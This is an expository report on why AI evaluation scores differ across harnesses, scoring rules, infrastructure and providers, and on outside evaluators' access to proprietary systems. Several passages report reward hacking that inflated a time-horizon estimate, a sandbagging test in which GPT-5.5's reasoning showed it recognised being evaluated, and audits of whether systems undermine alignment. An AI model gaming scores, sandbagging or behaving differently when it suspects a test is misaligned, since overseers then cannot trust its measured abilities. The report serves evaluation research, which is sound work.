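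These tools don't share a format for results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides converters that turn logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness into a common format. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the AI and what settings they used, with an optional file for item-level results. Unknown settings are recorded as missing rather than filled in with defaults. The common format makes old results easier to compare, but it doesn't let an evaluation written for one harness run on another.

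### A refusal test on two AI systems

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how reliably AI systems refuse dangerous requests. It writes 100 requests and takes two measurements of each system. The refusal rate is the share of requests the system refuses. The refusal margin shows how close the system came to complying. An AI system writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The margin is the probability that the first token of the response begins a refusal, averaged over the requests.

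System A is an AI with public weights that the laboratory runs itself using a program called vLLM. System B is proprietary, and the laboratory reaches it through Anthropic's interface. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model* lists the interfaces from which Inspect can get token probabilities. The list includes vLLM but neither Anthropic nor Google. With capabilities named in Davison's style and invented scores, the results are:

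| Measurement | Required capabilities | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate | Receives-Text, Produces-Text | 90% | 96% |
| Refusal margin | Receives-Text, Returns-Token-Probabilities | 80% | Not supported |

If the harness scores the missing measurement as zero and averages the two rows, A gets 85% and B gets 48%. B looks much less safe, although it refused more requests. Leaving the blank out of the average is fairer but still misleading. B would get 96% against A's 85%, and part of that lead would come from skipping the measurement that lowered A's average. The laboratory should compare the refusal rates, 90% and 96%, and report that it could not measure B's margin.

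The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose an agent task tests whether an AI can break into a server, but the harness cannot pass B's commands to the necessary tools. B would score zero, and a reader could take that to mean B cannot hack, when nobody has tested whether it can.

The laboratory could fill the gap by sending each request to B 100 times and counting the refusals. This gives a rough estimate but would probably miss rare failures. If B had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying with a request, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing it comply in 100 attempts. The two methods also measure different things, since an answer can open like a refusal and then comply, so the report should give the substitute its own name.

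SciUnit separates missing capabilities from poor results. A model without a required capability gets "N/A", which has no numerical value, while a test that crashes gets an error score that counts as zero. Counting crashes as zero seems unwise for AI tests, since a bug in the harness would make a system look incapable.

Inspect leaves such errors out of the average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks. The AI gets one right and one wrong, the scoring software crashes on the third, and the AI grader returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports 50% accuracy, based on only the first two tasks. Inspect's standard labels for problems cover refusals, empty or badly formatted answers, and failures of the grader or scorer, but not a missing capability. Test authors can add their own label for this, but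 if every laboratory invents a different one, software that combines their results may not match the equivalent labels.

A score that leaves out tests that were skipped or never run should also show how many were left out. Llama Stack's *Provider Compatibility Matrix*, which reports how well different AI services support a common interface, has separate symbols for "tested and failing", "skipped (unsupported)" and "not tested". Every service in its summary has a 100% pass rate, but that rate is based on 133 tests for OpenAI and only two for Ollama.

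The software around an AI can distort a refusal test even when every capability is present. In March 2026, Meridian Labs made its version of Claude Code retry refusals up to three times by default (Meridian Labs, 2026). If a system refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses the original attempt and all three retries is 41%. Retrying is sensible when a tester wants the agent to finish a coding task, but it would make the measured refusal rate too low. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request, Inspect can also pass it to another Claude system if the tester turns this option on. The final answer then comes from a different AI, so anyone who scores it needs to check the log to see which system answered.

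### Identical set-ups or the best set-up for each system

Testers disagree about whether to give two AI systems the same harness or find the best one for each, even when both systems have every capability the test requires. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the choice depends on the claim the tester wants to support. To show that one system outperforms another, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. To show what a system can do, the tester should use the strongest set-up a capable user might reasonably build. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount.

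An identical set-up makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI abilities, uses the same tasks and scoring for every system, with a small set of scaffolds, to measure time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system is expected to complete with a given reliability. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks and moved from an older harness to Inspect, it announced the change and retested the systems.

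A shared harness may leave out something one system needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs better on long hacking exercises when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the relevant information from earlier steps as the record of the work grows. A harness without compaction would underestimate GPT-5.5, perhaps by more than it underestimates a rival.

Scores also depend on how many tokens a system is allowed to use. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound and, where possible, reporting the expected cost of each success. An attack that works 2% of the time at $10 an attempt costs about $500 per success, which many attackers could afford.

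When testers give each system its best set-up, they may work harder on one system than on another, and a developer usually knows more about its own. If a company spent three months improving the harness for its own AI and an afternoon on a competitor's, the scores would partly reflect that difference in effort. OpenAI concedes that designing a special harness for every task and system is currently impractical.

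For tests of coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness. Anyone can inspect its code, but OpenAI may still have designed it around the habits of its own AI systems. Testing each system in a standard set of harnesses is safer. Suppose system A scores 60% and system B 50% in Codex CLI, but A scores 48% and B 58% in Claude Code. The two harnesses rank the systems in opposite orders. Taking each system's better score gives 60% and 58%, which suggests that they are about equally capable and that most of the gap comes from the harness. Testers should choose the set before seeing any results, so that they can't keep adding harnesses until their favourite wins.

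Neuroscientists have an easier version of this problem. Plesser and colleagues mention that PyNN leaves each simulator free to optimise how it runs a circuit. In the race to simulate the Potjans–Diesmann circuit, every team used methods suited to its own machine, and none had to give up speed to make the comparison fair. The equations determine what the circuit should do, so an optimisation that noticeably changed its activity would count as an error. But elicitation is supposed to change the result. No reference run exists for what an AI system can do, so a low score alone cannot show whether the system lacks an ability or the harness failed to bring it out.

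A high score can also mislead. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which an AI exploits a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. A harness that brings out more ability may also bring out more reward hacking, so OpenAI advises testers to review samples of the AI's work in every evaluation.

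OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the exact system, the harness, the budget and the checks for such distortions. That would let a reader tell a controlled comparison from an attempt to find a system's limit. The guidance does not settle how to choose a harness for tests of misaligned behaviour, such as whether an AI deceives its users. A harness that helps an AI work for longer may change which kinds of misbehaviour appear, so neither the shared harness nor the strongest one is an obvious default for those tests.

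## Why the same evaluation gives an AI system different scores

In 2023, two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, differed by 15 points. The HELM harness gave 63.7 and lm-evaluation-harness gave 48.8. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* recounts that researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and leaderboards, needed a lengthy investigation to trace the gap to the harnesses. Almost every other part of a test set-up can also change a score, though some parts matter far more than others.

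### Prompts, answer extraction and scoring rules

The wording of the prompt often affects scores less than one might expect. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how four evaluation libraries present it and found that each used a different prompt and that default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on gpt-oss, an OpenAI system with public weights, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings. With so few questions, a score of 77% on a single run has a standard error (the typical error from chance) of about 3 points, so these differences may be due to chance. Epoch AI warns that prompts can matter much more for agents.

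After the AI replies, the harness has to find the answer in the text. Batzner and colleagues found a case where this step failed completely. HELM's published results gave Pythia, a small AI from EleutherAI, a score of zero on an evaluation of reasoning from facts and rules. HELM treats a line break as the end of an answer on this evaluation. Each of Pythia's replies began with a line break, so the harness discarded the rest and scored an empty answer, which meant the zero didn't measure Pythia's reasoning. When Batzner and colleagues ran Pythia through different software, the replies were not empty and some were correct, though the scores were still low.

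Two laboratories with identical answers can still report different scores if they use different scoring rules. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks an AI to fix reported faults in real software. They calculated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. For a task with *c* successes in *m* attempts, these are

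$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}$$

and the overall score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in six of ten attempts. Any five of those attempts must include a success, because only four failed, so pass@5 is 100%. But only 6 of the 252 possible groups of five contain nothing but successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%. For a coding AI called DeepSWE-preview, the overall scores were 34.4% for one attempt, 52.9% for pass@5 and 15.5% for pass^5. An attacker who can try five times needs only one success, so pass@5 suits a test of hacking ability. A safeguard has to work every time, so pass^5 suits it better.

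Sometimes two scoring rules even share a name. Perplexity measures how badly an AI predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report that the same predictions from Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 when the calculation averages over tokens and 8.79 when it averages over words.

### Scaffolds and budgets

The largest differences tend to come from scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, Batzner and colleagues list these scores:

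| AI | With Claude Code | With CORE-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Anthropic's newer AI did far better than the one it replaced when tested with Claude Code, but a tester who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer one was worse.

Other combinations show almost no effect. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, published a copy of the version 2.0 leaderboard in which GPT-5.5 scored 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2% in three scaffolds. Each score had a margin of error of about two points, so the differences could be due to chance.

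Limits on tokens and time also affect scores, as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks showed, and a limit that is generous for one AI may be tight for another. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on version 4.0 and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or reached its output limit, even though every task allowed eight hours. The testers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. A shorter time limit would probably have widened the gap between the two systems' scores without changing what either could do.

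### Computing resources and serving providers

An agent that writes and runs programs can fail a test because it has too little memory or processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's computers stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's computers allowed it to do so briefly.

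Anthropic then ran the same Claude system and harness with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The drop in failures explains only part of the gain. Tripling the recommended resources cut failures to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were now helping the AI solve tasks.

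In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AIs begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the computer runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the limit determines which approach works. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

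Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. Terminal-Bench used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

Terminal-Bench has also adopted version numbers that show whether old results can be reused. If the first number changes, testers must run the tasks again. If the second changes, they need only rescore the existing answers, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Changes between versions can be substantial. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 altered 28 tasks, and that pass rates rose most where outdated software, unsuitable resources or faulty instructions had caused failures.

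An agent's score also depends on what it can access from the test computer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes on the SWE-bench Pro evaluation. When Cursor hid the software's later history and restricted internet access, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own AI, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions widened the gap between them from 12 points to 19.

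Many companies offer the same public-weight AIs on their own computers, and an AI's score can depend on which company runs it. Epoch AI tested several of these AIs on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs. Some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, and some cut answers off earlier than their advertised limits. In one case, an intermediary failed to pass the provider a setting for how much the AI should reason, so the AI performed the same on low, medium and high. Providers had more trouble with newly released AIs, which testers are in the greatest hurry to assess.

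The interface can affect the score even when the developer is also the provider. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, an evaluation in which a second AI plays the user, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one that most providers support.

### Random sampling and temperature zero

AI systems normally choose each token partly at random, so their scores vary even when nothing in the set-up changes. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of AI, scaffold and temperature ten times each, and the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one AI's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the testers restored the software to the same starting state each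 time. Differences that arise early in a run have more opportunities to grow when the task is long.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the AI always pick the most probable token, but scores can still vary between runs. At temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs of Qwen3-32B in one scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The setting can also change the ability being measured. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold, so a tester who chose zero for repeatability would have underestimated the model by 11 percentage points.

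*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, identified why an AI can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company asked an AI with public weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

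Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI system's answers vary because servers split up their additions differently depending on how many requests they handle together, so an answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, but Thinking Machines showed that the calculations in question give the same result every time if the inputs are the same. Once a rounding difference changes one token, everything after it can change, much as tiny numerical differences spread through Davison and colleagues' network of 5,000 neurons.

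Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In its demonstration, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Results can still differ between chip types and software versions. The method also requires control of the server, which outside testers of a proprietary system do not have.

### Every Eval Ever

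When two scores disagree, a tester needs to know which of these conditions differed. Every Eval Ever, the common format for results that Batzner and colleagues presented in June 2026, provides a place to record them, as SED-ML does for simulation experiments. Its records have five blocks:

| Block | Contents | Example of a problem it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they also developed the AI, and whether the score comes from a run or a publication | A developer's score that nobody else has checked |
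| AI | Its exact name and the company that served it, or the software that ran it locally | A faulty provider |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, prompt template, tools and similar choices | Two runs with different token limits |
| Results | Each score, how to interpret it, and its uncertainty | Perplexity per token in one report and per word in another |
| Items (optional) | Every prompt, answer and score, with any use of tools and the method of extracting the answer | Answers cut to nothing before scoring |

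Each record must also name the harness. The results block specifies whether a lower number is better, because 0.31 would be a good score for toxic language but a poor one for coding tasks.

The converters must handle harnesses that store this information in different ways. Inspect keeps a whole run in one structured log. HELM spreads it over several files, so the converter has to combine the prompts from one with the scores from another. The lm-evaluation-harness saves individual answers only if the tester asked for them. If an item has no numerical score, the lm-evaluation-harness converter records a zero and marks the answer wrong, which is questionable because it makes a missing result look like a failure.

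Contributors cannot overwrite a record once the collection has accepted it. Instead, they add a corrected version and link it to the original. If people disagree about a result, the maintainers label it as disputed rather than deciding who is right. Both LLaMA scores count as valid records, each listed with its harness.

By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 AI systems and 31 formats, but most of the records lacked detail. Averaged over the formats, only 27% of rows included the company or service that ran the AI, and 23% included the temperature. These averages weight every format equally, regardless of its size. Across all rows, the service was missing or unknown in more than 98%. Some of those details may be in the original publications, since 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. But a tester would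 have to go back to each paper to find them.

### Three AI systems on fourteen HELM evaluations

To find out whether such records help explain disagreements, Batzner and colleagues re-ran Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on 14 HELM evaluations. They converted HELM's published results and their own to the common format and compared the scores item by item. They matched items using a code calculated from the text of each question and its correct answer.

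One evaluation asks whether two product listings describe the same item. None of its questions matched for any of the three systems, even though both sides had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws from it with a fixed random seed. A newer version of a standard Python package had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different pairs. If the researchers had matched questions by number, they would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

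The remaining 39 combinations could be compared. The largest disagreement was Pythia's score of zero, the result of the line breaks. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each AI. WikiFact uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If an AI has a probability *p* of answering an item correctly, two independent runs agree on it with probability

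$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is about 92% if *p* is 4%. An AI that gets nearly everything wrong can therefore have a high rate of agreement simply because both runs fail. At a *p* of 50%, two runs of a flawless set-up would agree only half the time. The WikiFact comparison was also uneven, since the published records kept one answer per question and the new ones kept five.

Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not determine whether the software, the hardware or something else had caused them. The item-level records showed where the scores differed, but the published records lacked the details of how HELM had run the AI. For Pythia's missing answers, the researchers had to reconstruct those details from HELM's original files and source code.

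### Evaluation Cards and item-level records

A reader who just wants to know whether to trust a score is unlikely to search through such records. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine them with descriptions of the evaluations and present four signals:

- Reproducibility: does the report give the settings that someone would need to run the test again?
- Completeness: how much of the recommended documentation exists for the evaluation?
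- Provenance: who reported the score, and did they develop the AI?
- Comparability: do scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge by more than 5%?

One display gives researchers the missing settings in detail, and another explains the problems in ordinary language for policymakers.

When the reproducibility signal was applied to about 100,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of AI, evaluation and scoring rule received a warning because at least one basic setting was missing. Usually, only the temperature and the token limit were required. Where developers and outsiders had both tested an AI on the same evaluation, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained 17% of them on average.

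Only 1.8% of the pairs of AI system and evaluation had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%). This share may not hold for AI scores in general, because organisations may be more likely to repeat tests that are popular or disputed. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, so it will flag many differences that are just noise on a small evaluation and could miss a real one on a large evaluation.

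*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish their item-level records by default, because averages hide faults in the tests. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 items. One of its examples is a test of simple deduction, in which an AI is told, for instance, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and is then asked what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which AIs tended to get them right. The groups closely matched the answers, with all the questions whose answer was "sheep" in one group and nearly all those whose answer was "wolf" in another. The scores evidently depended on both deduction and which animals an AI tends to name.

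Critics object that published questions and answers may end up in the training data of later AIs and inflate their scores. According to the paper, developers can filter out questions they know about, and testers could delay publication or restrict access. Filtering works only if developers are willing to do it, so delay and restricted access seem to be the stronger answers. Another objection is that publishing the questions and answers takes extra work. The answers already exist once a test has run, so nobody has to pay to generate them again, but somebody still has to convert, check and store them.

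### Judging whether two laboratories agree

Suppose two laboratories give the same AI system the same 500 tasks. It passes 260 in laboratory 1 and 240 in laboratory 2, so the scores are 52% and 48%. Whether the second laboratory has reproduced the first one's result depends on which tasks the system passed in each:

| | Passed in laboratory 2 | Failed in laboratory 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed in laboratory 1 | 200 | 60 |
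| Failed in laboratory 1 | 40 | 200 |

With only the two averages, a tester has to treat the runs as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{500} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{500}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. A difference of 4 points is only 1.3 times as large, so an ordinary significance test would find no clear difference.

That calculation treats the laboratories as if each had drawn its own tasks, when in fact both used the same ones. A paired calculation removes the variation in difficulty that they share. It depends on the *b* = 60 tasks that the system passed only in laboratory 1 and the *c* = 40 that it passed only in laboratory 2, out of *n* = 500:

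$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{100 - \frac{20^2}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

The standard error falls to 2.0 points, which makes the 4-point difference just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paired calculation needs only an identifier and a pass or fail result for each task, so laboratories could do it without exchanging the system's answers.

A significance test still asks the wrong question. It looks for evidence of a difference, and a small or noisy test will often fail to find one. Two laboratories that ran only 20 tasks could almost always announce that their results did not differ significantly. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The laboratories first decide how large a difference they can tolerate, say 5 points, and then have to show that the true difference is smaller. In practice they calculate a 90% confidence interval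 and check that all of it lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% risk of error at each end.) Here it is

$$4 \pm 1.645 \times 2.0 \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 7.3$$

which extends beyond 5, so the laboratories have not established agreement. They have not established a difference of more than 5 points either, because much of the interval lies below that. They need more data.

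The tolerance should depend on how people will use the score. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any AI that passes half of these tasks, laboratory 1's result would trigger them and laboratory 2's would not, so a tolerance of 5 points would be too loose. The laboratories should also choose the tolerance before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want.

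One run at each laboratory is rarely enough to show that two set-ups are equivalent. Suppose the set-ups were identical, but the system's results still differed on about a fifth of the tasks by chance. To pass the equivalence test, the two scores would have to be within about 1.7 points, which would happen only about 60% of the time. If each laboratory ran every task ten times and averaged the results, the standard error would shrink to about 0.6 points, and identical set-ups would almost always pass.

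Repeated runs also help to find the cause of a disagreement. If the system solves a task in six of ten attempts in one laboratory and five of ten in the other, chance is a good explanation. If it succeeds in all ten attempts in one and none in the other, the laboratories should look for a missing tool, a memory limit or a scoring mistake. Anthropic advises spreading the runs over several days and times of day, because it has noticed, though not formally measured, that pass rates change with the load on its servers. A single run could happen at a time when server load lowers the pass rate on many tasks at once. The standard errors above would not account for this, because they are calculated as if chance affected each task separately.

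Before comparing results, each laboratory should repeat its own test to see how much its scores vary, as van Albada and colleagues did with their reference simulator. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, scores from repeated runs of 500 coding tasks typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so two runs of the same set-up would typically differ by about 2 points. A gap of 4 points would be unusual but not extraordinary, even if neither laboratory had made a mistake.

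## What changes when the tested AI system is proprietary

A student who doubts a published simulation of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit can install NEST for free, choose the version the original team used, read the code that updates each neuron, and run the circuit on a laptop. Someone else can try the same thing ten years later. The old version may be hard to run on a new computer, but nobody can withdraw it, because anyone may keep a copy.

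Outside testers of a proprietary AI system can only send text to the developer's computers and get text back. The developer decides which system answers, how long it stays available and how much of its work the testers see.

### What outside testers lose

A product's name does not reliably identify a version, because the developer can retrain the AI, adjust its filters or alter the interface without renaming the product. For example, a run that relied on a temperature setting cannot be repeated by a tester who moves to the version of Anthropic's interface that rejects them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a system may also change so much in its last weeks of development that outside evaluators test something different from what the public gets.

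An older case shows how easily people can misread such a change as a loss of ability. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers, all of them prime, was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that neither version could really do the task. The March version tended to guess "prime" and the June version "not prime". Researchers could work this out because OpenAI was still serving both versions.

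Developers eventually retire old versions of their systems. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early coding system that researchers had used in about 100 papers. After protests, it let researchers apply for continued access. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every system it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. Those systems could then be tested again later, but only if Anthropic agrees to run them.

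Hidden instructions and filters make it hard to tell what a score measures. Suppose a system can complete half the tasks in a hacking test, but a filter blocks 90% of its attempts, so it scores 5%. An unfiltered system that can complete only 5% of the tasks gets the same score. An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell that the first system would be far more dangerous if someone found a way around the filter.

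Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide that text from customers. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, so its answers gave no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. The system might therefore behave differently when it does not suspect a test, which someone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to consider.

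Some systems never reach customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the systems that existed on July 15, 2026. The most capable was an internal system called "Model 2", which outsiders could not test through a public interface.

Terms of use can restrict testing even when access to a system is for sale. OpenAI's 2024 terms forbade customers from bypassing its safety measures, but testing those measures requires trying to bypass them. A developer can grant permission, but it then chooses who tests its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may prevent a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. The developer can also read whatever is sent to its servers, so running a secret test may reveal the questions.

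### Four levels of access

An outside tester's position depends on what the developer agrees to provide. The table describes four common or proposed arrangements.

| Access | What testers can do | Claims they can check | Who could repeat the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Send requests to the product as sold | How the product behaves with its filters and instructions in place | Any customer, until the developer changes or retires the version |
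| Fuller interface | Turn filters off, use a version without refusal training, read the reasoning and sometimes get token probabilities | What the AI can do, and how far its safeguards prevent it | Other evaluators with the same contract and version |
| Weights or activations on the developer's premises | Examine or alter the AI's internal calculations | Whether the AI has abilities that its answers don't reveal | Other visitors whom the developer admits |
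| Staff-like access | Use internal tools, read unpublished results and question employees | Whether the published tests fairly represent what the company knows | Another embedded team, if the records survive |

Deeper access lets testers check more, but fewer people can then check the testers' work. Thousands of customers can check a claim about the public product, but perhaps only half a dozen people can check one that rests on conversations with a company's engineers. Even they cannot reproduce it in the systems biologists' sense, because they have no procedure to run again.

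Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, partly to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The first level already goes beyond the public interface by including versions of the AI without safety training, its reasoning text and the ability to turn filters off. The second adds token probabilities, control over how the system samples its answers, and *fine-tuning*, or training the AI further on the tester's own examples to bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. The third adds full access to the AI's internal calculations and to the company's complete test reports.

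They expect the third level to give the most accurate results, because experiments on AIs with public weights have uncovered harmful behaviour that questions and answers alone missed. But they found no case of outside evaluators using it on a proprietary system by January 2026. They consider the second level already "clearly within reach".

Their framework treats time as a separate part of access. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually not to design new tests or rerun failed ones. For a comparison between laboratories, time and a stable version may matter more than the deepest access. Two laboratories that each need ten runs of 500 tasks can compare results without seeing the AI's internal calculations, as long as the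 system doesn't change partway through.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers worry that outsiders will leak information or lose it to thieves. METR (2026) describes two incidents at its organisation. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI systems and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left open by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it regards both as near misses. An evaluator with access to an unreleased system would be a more valuable target.

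Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that token probabilities, which may look harmless, can expose part of an AI's design that its developer keeps secret. For example, a language AI's last step might multiply a list of 4,000 internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of 100,000 possible tokens. The resulting lists of scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, however much the requests vary. A competitor who collects slightly more than 4,000 of these lists can therefore use standard linear algebra to find the number 4,000, which helps them estimate the AI's size.

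Misuse is a third concern, because a version without refusal training would also help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries let inspectors see secrets through confidentiality agreements, expiring accounts, logs of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. A developer can also let evaluators examine an AI's internal calculations through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. These measures address the worry about theft fairly well, but they take staff time, and the paper does not test them at an AI company. They also do little for readers, because a confidentiality agreement keeps secret the evidence they would need to check the evaluator's conclusion.

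### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving METR staff-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

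Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether any finding depended on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges. The objection about authority is hard to answer, since Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR could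 disclose this publicly if it happened, which would embarrass Anthropic but would not restore METR's access.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI systems. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

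Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether OpenAI's systems try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when employees use the systems, and whether someone reading the systems' reasoning text would notice it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests by Transluce staff.

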